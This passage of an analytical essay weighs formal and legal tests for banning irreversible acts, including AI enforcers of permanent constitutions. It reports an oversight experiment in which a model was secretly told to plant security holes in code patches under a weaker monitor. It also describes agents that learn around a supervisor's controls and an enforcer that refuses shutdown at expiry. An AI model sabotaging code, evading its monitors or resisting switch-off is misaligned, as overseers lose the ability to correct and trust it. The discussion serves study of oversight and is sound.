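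In planning law, the European Court of Justice has held that developers can't escape an environmental assessment by splitting one project into several. This rule works against a single developer, but not against fifty firms acting independently.

A shared budget would deal with them by capping the total and subtracting each act's score from what remains. With a lifetime budget of 0.05, five clearances use it up and the sixth firm's is forbidden. The sixth firm will object that its act is no worse than the others. If the budget goes to whoever applies first, everyone has a reason to do irreversible things early, which is the opposite of what the ban is for. If each of the 193 UN member states gets an equal share, a single clearance uses up the shares of 39 countries, so they would need a market in permits, and rich countries would buy most of them.

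A permanent ban has to make the budget last. Spread evenly over the ten thousand years that MacAskill mentions for a long reflection, 0.05 comes to 0.000005 a year, and one clearance uses up two thousand years' allowance. If each generation instead used half of what it inherited, the eleventh would start with about a thousandth of the original amount. The rule would also have to specify whether losses from droughts and diseases count against the budget. Counting them could leave people with no right to do anything lasting after a bad century, while excluding them would leave the total loss without a cap.

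### Errors in the estimate

A limit also depends on how well enforcers can forecast the score. If the permanent regime scores 0.67 and the limit is 0.05, the law forbids any act with more than a 7.5% chance of leading to that regime. If the true chance is 15% and the enforcers estimate 5%, they allow a serious risk of dictatorship. If it is 1% and they estimate 10%, they forbid something nearly harmless. Even with accurate forecasts, the law would allow ten acts that each carry an independent 7% chance, and together these have about a 52% chance of producing the regime.

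Rare disasters make this harder. Suppose people submit 10,000 proposals a year, ten of them are truly dangerous, and enforcers judge 95% of each kind correctly. They stop nine or ten dangerous proposals a year and about 500 harmless ones, so roughly 98% of the acts they forbid are harmless. They also miss one dangerous act every two years on average. To keep the chance of any miss in a century below 10%, they could miss no more than about one in 10,000 dangerous proposals.

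Lindner and colleagues suggest that, instead of forbidding an act, a high score could prompt the AI system to ask its designer for guidance. A society could similarly send high-scoring proposals to a parliament or a court. That would allow many of the 500 harmless acts, but it would not catch dangerous acts that score low by mistake.

Overman and Bayati's method, in which overseers compare each proposed act with a cautious default, lets the penalty weight correct itself from experience. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the weight $\lambda$ changes after every act:

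$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm from act $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the target rate of harm, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5%, one fully harmful act raises the weight as much as 19 harmless acts lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm ends up at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

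In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, one each at low, medium and high effort. For half of the high-effort patches, on average, it had a secret instruction to insert a security hole. Ten runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The low-effort patch served as the cautious default.

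| Rule for choosing the patch | Patches with a planted hole | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of harm follow the targets closely. In another run, the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% halfway through, and the harm rate stayed within about two points of the target. In a text-based adventure game with ethical choices, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. But in the software test, limiting harm greatly reduced the number of issues solved. At a target of 5%, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more issues than it would have by always taking the low-effort patch, and about half as many as without oversight.

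Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and this rules the method out for the worst acts a ban would cover. The weight rises only after harm has occurred. Even with a target of zero, their bound allows up to $(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1$ fully harmful acts, where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is the weight at which the system always chooses the default. If those are 0 and 10 and $\eta$ is 1, the bound allows eleven such acts, but even one permanent dictatorship would be too many. The method also needs somebody to observe the harm soon after each act, and it needs a harmless default, which a society may not have.

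It would suit the fifty firms much better. Each clearance is small and visible within months, so a regulator could tighten the rules whenever the yearly loss exceeded its target.

### Keeping a way back, or a way to stop it

Two other papers from 2026 replace the score with a simpler question about what people could still do after the act. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) asks what it would cost to undo an act whose result is uncertain. An act is reversible within a budget $k$ if every possible result has a way back that costs at most $k$. The weak version counts the lowest-cost way back if all goes well. The strong version requires a plan that stays within the budget however things turn out.

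In an example from Canonaco and colleagues, a shopping agent needs 1 unit to undo putting an item in a basket. Undoing an order takes at least 12 units if the item has already shipped, because the agent has to return it, search again and put a new one in the basket. The strong budget has no upper bound, since the item may keep selling out before the agent can add it. They propose that an agent act alone when the strong budget is small and otherwise ask a human.

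A legislature would find this easier to use than an average over all possible states, because people already estimate the cost of repairs. It also distinguishes possible recovery from guaranteed recovery. A country that leaves the European Union can rejoin on a small budget if every member agrees, but it has no plan that works whatever the members decide. But the method ignores how likely each result is, so an act has no strong budget if it carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of an irreparable outcome, as almost everything a government does.

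Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, define reversibility for groups of AI agents that keep learning after people put them to work. They don't require the world to return to an earlier state. A group is reversible as long as an authorised supervisor can still stop a specified harmful effect and keep the useful service running. If $\mathcal{J}(h)$ is the set of interventions open to the supervisor after history $h$, the feasible ones are

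$$\mathcal{F}_h = \{J \in \mathcal{J}(h) : \text{Risk}_h(J) \le \epsilon,\ \text{Service}_h(J) \ge u\}$$

Risk is the worst-case probability of the harmful effect over a fixed period, allowing for the ways the agents may adapt. The group stays under control if this set is never empty as the group grows.

In one example, AI agents run a delivery company. At first, every delivery needs a fresh route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Later, some agents learn to store old routes and others learn to repair broken links, and vans keep entering the closed region although every agent acts within its permissions. Suppose a feasible intervention must have a risk of at most 1% and a service level of at least 80%. Withholding routes now has a risk of 30%, so it is no longer feasible. Shutting the company down has no risk but provides no service, so it isn't feasible either.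 If the supervisor had earlier installed a gate that checks each van's authorisation before it leaves, with a risk of 0.5% and a service level of 90%, one feasible intervention would remain.

Han and Boyle want supervisors to test a replacement control before the old one stops working, and to record what each control assumes and which changes should trigger a new check. They also suggest separating the right to restrict from the right to restore, because stopping something needs less evidence than starting it again. These proposals would help whoever supervised AI enforcers. But the paper is a research agenda without experiments, and Han and Boyle leave open who should set the risk ceiling and the service floor, which determine "whose risk and whose service count".

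The definition has a serious gap when applied to a society. The permanent regime in the six-state model would pass the test, because its rulers are the authorised supervisor and can stop anything they dislike. The test makes sense only if somebody independent of the rulers can intervene against them. The definition also covers only effects that people can still stop, so the test gives no result for the loss of the ecosystem once it has happened.

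### Three real acts

The tests give different results when applied to real cases. The table treats each act as a change in one yes-or-no feature of the world and uses undiscounted reachability for humanity as a whole. For AUP, it assumes ten equally valued goals and counts both gains and losses. Eradicating smallpox makes five of the goals 20% more attainable, losing a species makes one 10% less attainable, and an open release makes six 10% more attainable. These percentages are illustrative. A ban with a limit of 0.05 would forbid every act that scores higher.

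| Act | Relative reachability | AUP | Can somebody still intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradicating smallpox | 0 while laboratories keep the virus, 0.50 if nobody could bring it back | 0.10 | Yes, vaccines could contain an outbreak |
| Making a species extinct | 0.50 | 0.01 | Nothing is left to stop |
| Publishing the weights of an AI model | 0 if all holders would delete their copies, 0.50 if one refuses | 0.06 | No |

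Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Assembly declared it eradicated in 1980. A reachability rule permits the eradication only because two laboratories, in Atlanta and near Novosibirsk, still hold the virus and could in principle release it. Under that rule, the irreversible act would be destroying those stocks, which the Assembly has repeatedly discussed. Even that might be reversible, since Canadian scientists reported in 2018 that they had rebuilt the related horsepox virus from pieces of DNA they had ordered. No sensible law should make the legality of ending smallpox depend on whether two laboratories keep the virus.

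AUP forbids eradicating the disease because it penalizes gains in attainable utility as well as losses. Lindner and colleagues note that an impact penalty would also discourage the AI system in their chemical plant example from removing carbon dioxide from the air for free. Counting only losses solves this, as long as no listed goal requires the disease.

Reachability gives the same score, 0.50, to the extinction of the passenger pigeon, which hunters wiped out by 1914, and that of the Guinea worm, a parasite that health workers are trying to eliminate. If the drafters list all species together, the next extinction scores 0.50 only if they first delete the species that are already extinct. If they keep the roughly 900 extinctions on the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, one more scores practically zero. AUP scores the pigeon's extinction below the limit because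 few people's goals require any particular bird, and that same attitude let hunters exterminate it.

In 2003, scientists briefly reversed an extinction by cloning the Pyrenean ibex from frozen cells of the last one, which had died in 2000. The clone died a few minutes after birth.

When a company publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a public file-sharing network. Humanity could in theory delete every copy, so joint reachability gives a score of 0, but a test that allows for one uncooperative holder gives 0.50. The second score would be the same whether the model was a spam filter or could help somebody build a biological weapon. It would also be the same for any scientific paper, since nobody can unpublish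 one.

Han and Boyle's test works better here. They note that when agents span many organisations, "no administrator controls every copy", which describes open weights well. But their test concerns a specified harmful effect. Publishing a spam filter passes because the risk is low without any intervention, whereas publishing a model with dangerous abilities fails because nobody could withdraw them. The result is still only as reliable as the estimate of what people will do with the model after retraining it. The chance of a mistake also rises when several developers make that estimate separately. If ten companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes it.

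A ban aimed at AI systems could use AUP's concern with gains more directly. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an OECD post by civil-society contributors, includes a proposed wording for a prohibition on power-seeking. It would cover any act that gives an AI system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which is nearly a verbal statement of AUP. The contributors expect such definitions to start with separate boundaries for clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable acts, and they want experts to narrow the grey area between them through case studies. Developers would then have to prove that their systems stay within the acceptable limits. The contributors admit that developers of current language models probably couldn't do this.

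### How existing law words it

Environmental law has used the word "irreversible" for decades without defining it by a formula. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This creates a duty to consider acting but forbids nothing, and the term "cost-effective" still lets governments weigh the damage against the cost of preventing it.

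Courts have had to decide what the phrase means. In *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), a dispute over a mobile phone mast in Sydney, the judge listed factors that include the scale of the threat, the value of what is at risk, how long the damage would last, and how difficult and expensive it would be to reverse. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage and real scientific doubt about it, the developer has to show that the threat is negligible. The list covers much of what the formulas are meant to measure, as well as the difficulty and expense of recovery, which reachability leaves out. But judges weigh the factors case by case, so two judges could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

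The United States has tried something closer to a strict limit. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly complete Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The government had already spent more than $100 million on the dam, but the Court found that Congress meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress then created a committee that could grant exemptions, and when the committee refused one for the dam, Congress exempted it by statute in 1979. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, where they survived. In 2025 a team led from Yale concluded that the snail darter was never a separate species.

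The constraint held for about fifteen months against a moderately valuable project. Nobody had the power to exempt the dam until Congress changed the law, and a permanent ban would rule out such a change. Whoever applied the ban would have to judge both the biology and the rest of a case like this one correctly the first time.

Treaties can be more precise when their subject is narrow. The Environmental Modification Convention, in force since 1978 and unlimited in duration, forbids countries to attack each other by manipulating the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The negotiators recorded that "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season. These numbers are crude, but any country can check them, whereas it could not check a sum over all possible states.

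### A price for lost flexibility

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice under uncertainty has an easily overlooked downside, because it gives up the chance to use later information. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value.

Suppose developing a wild valley is irreversible and yields 60 in each of two periods. Leaving it wild yields 50 in the first period and either 100 or 10, with equal probability, in the second. People will find out which before they have to choose again.

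| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Never develop | 50 | 55 | 105 |
| Wait, then choose | 50 | 80 | 130 |

People who wait can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 100 and develop it for 60 if it doesn't, so the second period is worth 80 on average. Someone who ignored what they would learn would expect only 60 from the second period, the better of 55 for keeping the valley and 60 for developing it. They would value waiting at 110 and developing now at 120, so they would develop now. The quasi-option value is the difference between 80 and 60, or 20. Charging 20 for immediate development lowers its value to 100, and the developer waits.

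The charge doesn't stop every development. If the valley would yield 75 in the first period instead of 60, developing now is worth 135, which is more than waiting, so a developer who has to pay the charge still goes ahead. The result also depends on learning, because the quasi-option value is zero if nobody will learn anything new before the second period.

A permanent ban does worst in the table, at 105, because it forbids development even after people learn that the valley is worth only 10. It can still make sense if the people choosing later can't be trusted. Suppose the valley might be worth 300 instead of 100. The ban is then worth 205 on average, and waiting is worth 230 if the later choice is sensible. The ban is better if there is more than about a 21% chance that a future government will develop the valley even when it is worth 300.

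Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that AI systems that maximise expected value will systematically ignore this kind of value and commit too early, because they treat a decision as a one-off calculation. The example suggests that the error comes only from leaving out the later choice, since a system that plans over both periods finds the 130 by ordinary expected value. Li also cites Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who in 1994 compared an irreversible investment to using up a financial option and concluded that it should clear a higher threshold than a reversible one.

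Quasi-option value fits the argument for a long reflection well. But it requires a probability for each thing people might learn and a common unit for forests, freedoms and money, which a ban was meant to make unnecessary. It also requires someone to collect the charge for an irreversible act. A government can charge the developer of a valley, but the founders of a permanent regime would have abolished the institutions that could charge them.

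## Whether a permanent ban passes its own test

The founders of a permanent regime can abolish any court that might punish them, so a permanent ban needs an enforcer that nobody can abolish. Advanced AI might provide one. But such an enforcer would be very hard to remove, so adopting the ban might itself be an irreversible act.

### How AI could enforce a text indefinitely

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a four-step method for a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal robots, and refer unclear cases to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places. Finally, it reloads the original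 to check that later versions, which have kept learning, still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Two countries could bind themselves by treaty in the same way, without a dominant power. Each would need proof that all of the other's military and police AIs follow the treaty, so inspectors would need to be able to read an AGI's goals from its weights. MacAskill claims only that future advances would make this possible in principle.

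Copies protect the enforcer against accidents. If five copies judge each case separately, and each has a 1% chance of a random error, a majority will be wrong in about one case in 100,000. But if the drafters made a mistake in the text, all five copies will apply it.

Learning is a harder problem, because an enforcer has to understand new inventions, but its goals may shift as it learns. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests restarting unchanged copies of the enforcer for difficult cases, giving each a different summary of the facts and comparing their verdicts. If they still disagree, a cautious institution could choose a safe compromise and keep its AIs away from the argument that caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy, or all technological and social change, which would defeat the purpose of a ban meant to give people time to reflect.

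Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that an institution could store its goals without error and defend itself. They are less sure that it could prevent its AIs' goals from drifting, though they know of no credible objection to total stability. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

They also assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would need enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or leaving to settle uninhabited space. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that this depends on the "utopian thought" that the great powers will agree to set up and arm such a body. He adds that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting lock-in resulted from conquest. In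 his later essay, MacAskill suggests that agreement may not be needed, because very rapid AI progress could leave one country or alliance far stronger than all the others. That would make a lasting enforcer more feasible, but also more like the regime that the ban is supposed to prevent.

### The ban's own score

Suppose the society in the six-state model has an intact ecosystem and a plural government, and it adopts a ban that forever prevents both the loss of the ecosystem and the founding of the permanent regime. People can still federate and separate again, so two of the six states remain reachable. Losing access to the other four gives the ban an undiscounted relative reachability score of 4/6, or 0.67.

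Founding the permanent regime scores 0.67, the same as the ban, so no limit forbids the regime and allows the ban. A limit of 0.05 forbids both acts, and a limit of 0.7 allows both. The other measures don't separate them either. Empowerment falls to 1 bit in both cases, and AUP with random goals gives both a score of 0.22.

The tie arises because each formula weights all states equally. Relative reachability reflects the fact that the ban and the regime rule out different states, but it adds up the same number of losses for each. A narrower ban that permanently forbids only the loss of the ecosystem also produces a tie, because it rules out the three states in which the ecosystem is lost and scores 0.50, the same as destroying it.

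A different description of the world can break the tie in either direction. If it distinguishes nine variants of the intact ecosystem, the ban leaves 18 of 30 states within reach and scores 0.40, so a limit of 0.5 would allow the ban but forbid the regime. If it instead distinguishes eighteen cabinets under the permanent regime, the ban scores 0.95 and the regime 0.10.

The drafters would also have to decide whether the enforcer, a dominant AI institution that nobody can remove, counts as a permanent regime. If it does, the ban leaves only one state within reach, that regime with an intact ecosystem. The ban then scores 5/6, or 0.83, the same as destroying the ecosystem and founding the regime together.

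### What would happen without the ban

Suppose that, without a ban, there is a 1% chance each year that somebody founds the permanent regime. The chance that nobody has done so after a century is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, and after 500 years it is below 1%. Finnveden and his colleagues point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly end up in one. A ban that never fails keeps the chance of avoiding the regime at 1. Judged by that chance, the ban is very valuable, although its reachability score is as bad as the regime's.

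To see why the verdicts differ, consider the chance that each state will still be within reach in a hundred years:

| States | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Plural or federated, ecosystem intact (two states) | 0.37 | 1 |
| Plural or federated, ecosystem lost (two states) | 0.37 | 0 |
| Permanent regime, ecosystem intact or lost (two states) | 1 | 0 |

Relative reachability adds up the falls in reachability and ignores the rises, so the ban scores (2 × 0.37 + 2 × 1)/6, or about 0.46. Founding the regime today scores 0.24, because somebody would probably have founded it within the century anyway. Including the risk in the forecast therefore makes the ban score worse than the regime. The ban gets its favourable verdict from counting only the top row, which means deciding in advance that those two states are the ones worth keeping.

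The reachability verdict assumes that being able to become a dictatorship is as valuable as being able to remain free. The favourable verdict assumes that the 1% forecast is right, that the ban never fails and that nothing is lost with the other four states. If the forecast is right, the ban improves the odds over a century as long as the chance that its enforcer becomes the permanent regime on taking power is below 63%. But if the yearly risk without a ban is 0.01%, the society has a 99% chance of getting through the century without one, and the enforcer would have to be more than 99% safe.

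Even a successful ban would be a form of lock-in, because it settles an important feature of the future that was uncertain before. Finnveden and his colleagues admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash lock-in from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind. In a passage from his 2022 book quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill prefers removing the risk of value lock-in altogether to locking in even open-minded values. In the six-state model nobody can remove that risk without lock-in, because either people remain able to found the regime or something permanently stops them, which is itself a lock-in.

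### Exempting the ban

The drafters could write that no act except adopting the ban may score above the limit. This rule would be consistent, but they would be conceding that the score doesn't capture what is wrong with irreversible acts. They would also have to justify the exception. The obvious justification is that the ban prevents something worse, but a general who seized power permanently to keep out a worse dictator could say the same.

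To avoid this, the drafters would have to exempt one particular text by name, including any mistakes in it. They could get the same result with the state weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggest. If they gave the four states that the ban rules out a weight of zero, the ban would score 0. But people who might be badly wrong about what is good would then have permanently decided which futures count.

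### Letting people repeal it

If a simple majority can repeal the ban in one vote, all six states remain reachable and the undiscounted score is 0. With a discount of 0.99, the score is about 0.007, because the four forbidden states are one step further away. If there are three blocs and repeal needs all of them, no two can repeal the ban together, so the test of whether any two blocs could undo an act gives 0.67 again.

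A ban that a majority can repeal gives no protection from a majority that wants the regime, because that majority would repeal the ban first. Requiring two repeal votes ten years apart helps. Suppose the 1% yearly risk comes entirely from such majorities, so that one forms in about 10% of decades. If opinion in one decade doesn't affect the next, the two-vote rule raises the chance of avoiding the regime for a century from 37% to about 93%. If half of these majorities last into the following decade, the rule raises it only to about 66%.

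A ban that people can repeal is arguably not permanent, but it could still be protected from other kinds of change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al., Forethought) argues that an institution can be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, it could prevent revolution but let the population change the system by voting. AI enforcers could also stop coups and prevent the ban's text from changing through neglect or reinterpretation.

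This reply seems good for most purposes. In 1920 the United States began enforcing a constitutional ban on alcohol, and it repealed the ban in 1933. If AI had enforced a version without a repeal procedure, alcohol would still be illegal there. But under this reply, the enforcers would still judge whether a vote is genuine. Unless the text also specified who may vote, a group that could design the next generation's preferences could create whatever majority it wanted.

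A compromise would let people repeal everything except the right to repeal. Founding the permanent regime would destroy that right, so the regime would stay forbidden forever, but people could vote to allow the loss of the ecosystem. Four of the six states remain reachable, so the ban scores 2/6, or 0.33. A limit of 0.4 would allow this ban and forbid both acts the ban was written to prevent. With eighteen cabinets, though, the same ban scores 0.90.

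Germany's constitution has a similar structure. It forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy, but under another article it lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

### Expiry dates

The drafters could instead follow MacAskill's advice on major new laws and let the ban lapse unless legislators renew it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests setting the limit either as a fixed number of years or in "subjective" time, such as a certain amount of computation, so that renewal would come due sooner if AI sped up events. Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years and called enforcing one for longer "an act of force and not of right".

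If a ban expires after 20 years, its undiscounted score is 0, because people can reach every state eventually. With a discount of 0.99 a year, it scores about 0.12, which is above the limit of 0.05 used earlier. To meet that limit, the ban would have to expire within eight years.

The next table compares the options. For the ban with an expiry date, it assumes that legislators renew the ban nine times out of ten, and that once it lapses, they never bring it back and the yearly risk returns to 1%.

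| Form of the ban | Undiscounted score | Score with a discount of 0.99 | Chance of no permanent regime after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| No repeal | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Repeal by two votes ten years apart | 0 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Expiry every 20 years | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

An expiry date suits a ban on irreversible acts less well than it suits most laws. If a tax law lapses by accident, legislators can pass it again the next month. But if this ban lapsed for a month, a company could launch self-replicating probes, and renewing the ban would not bring them back.

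The enforcer may also refuse to stop on the expiry date. MacAskill describes how leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". An expiry date protects people only if somebody else can switch the enforcer off.

### Counting only losses that no majority could reverse

The drafters could also score the ban by the coalition test, counting a state as lost only if no later majority could make it reachable again. The permanent regime and a ban without a repeal procedure then each score 0.67, and the loss of the ecosystem scores 0.50. A ban that any majority can repeal scores 0, so with a limit of 0.05 it would pass its own test without an exemption, and both acts it targets would fail.

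This rule does not protect against majorities, since it still gives a score of 0 to taking away a minority's vote and to a regime that designs its subjects to approve of it. The rule would do little for people who want a ban mainly because they distrust the moral judgement of future majorities.

The rule also relies on the enforcer obeying a vote to repeal the ban. Its designers would have to build an AI that resists every attempt to disable it except a repeal vote, and that recognises such a vote correctly, perhaps centuries later. If the AI would refuse with probability $q$, the ban scores about $0.67q$. To stay within a limit of 0.05, the drafters would have to be at least 92.5% sure that it would obey.
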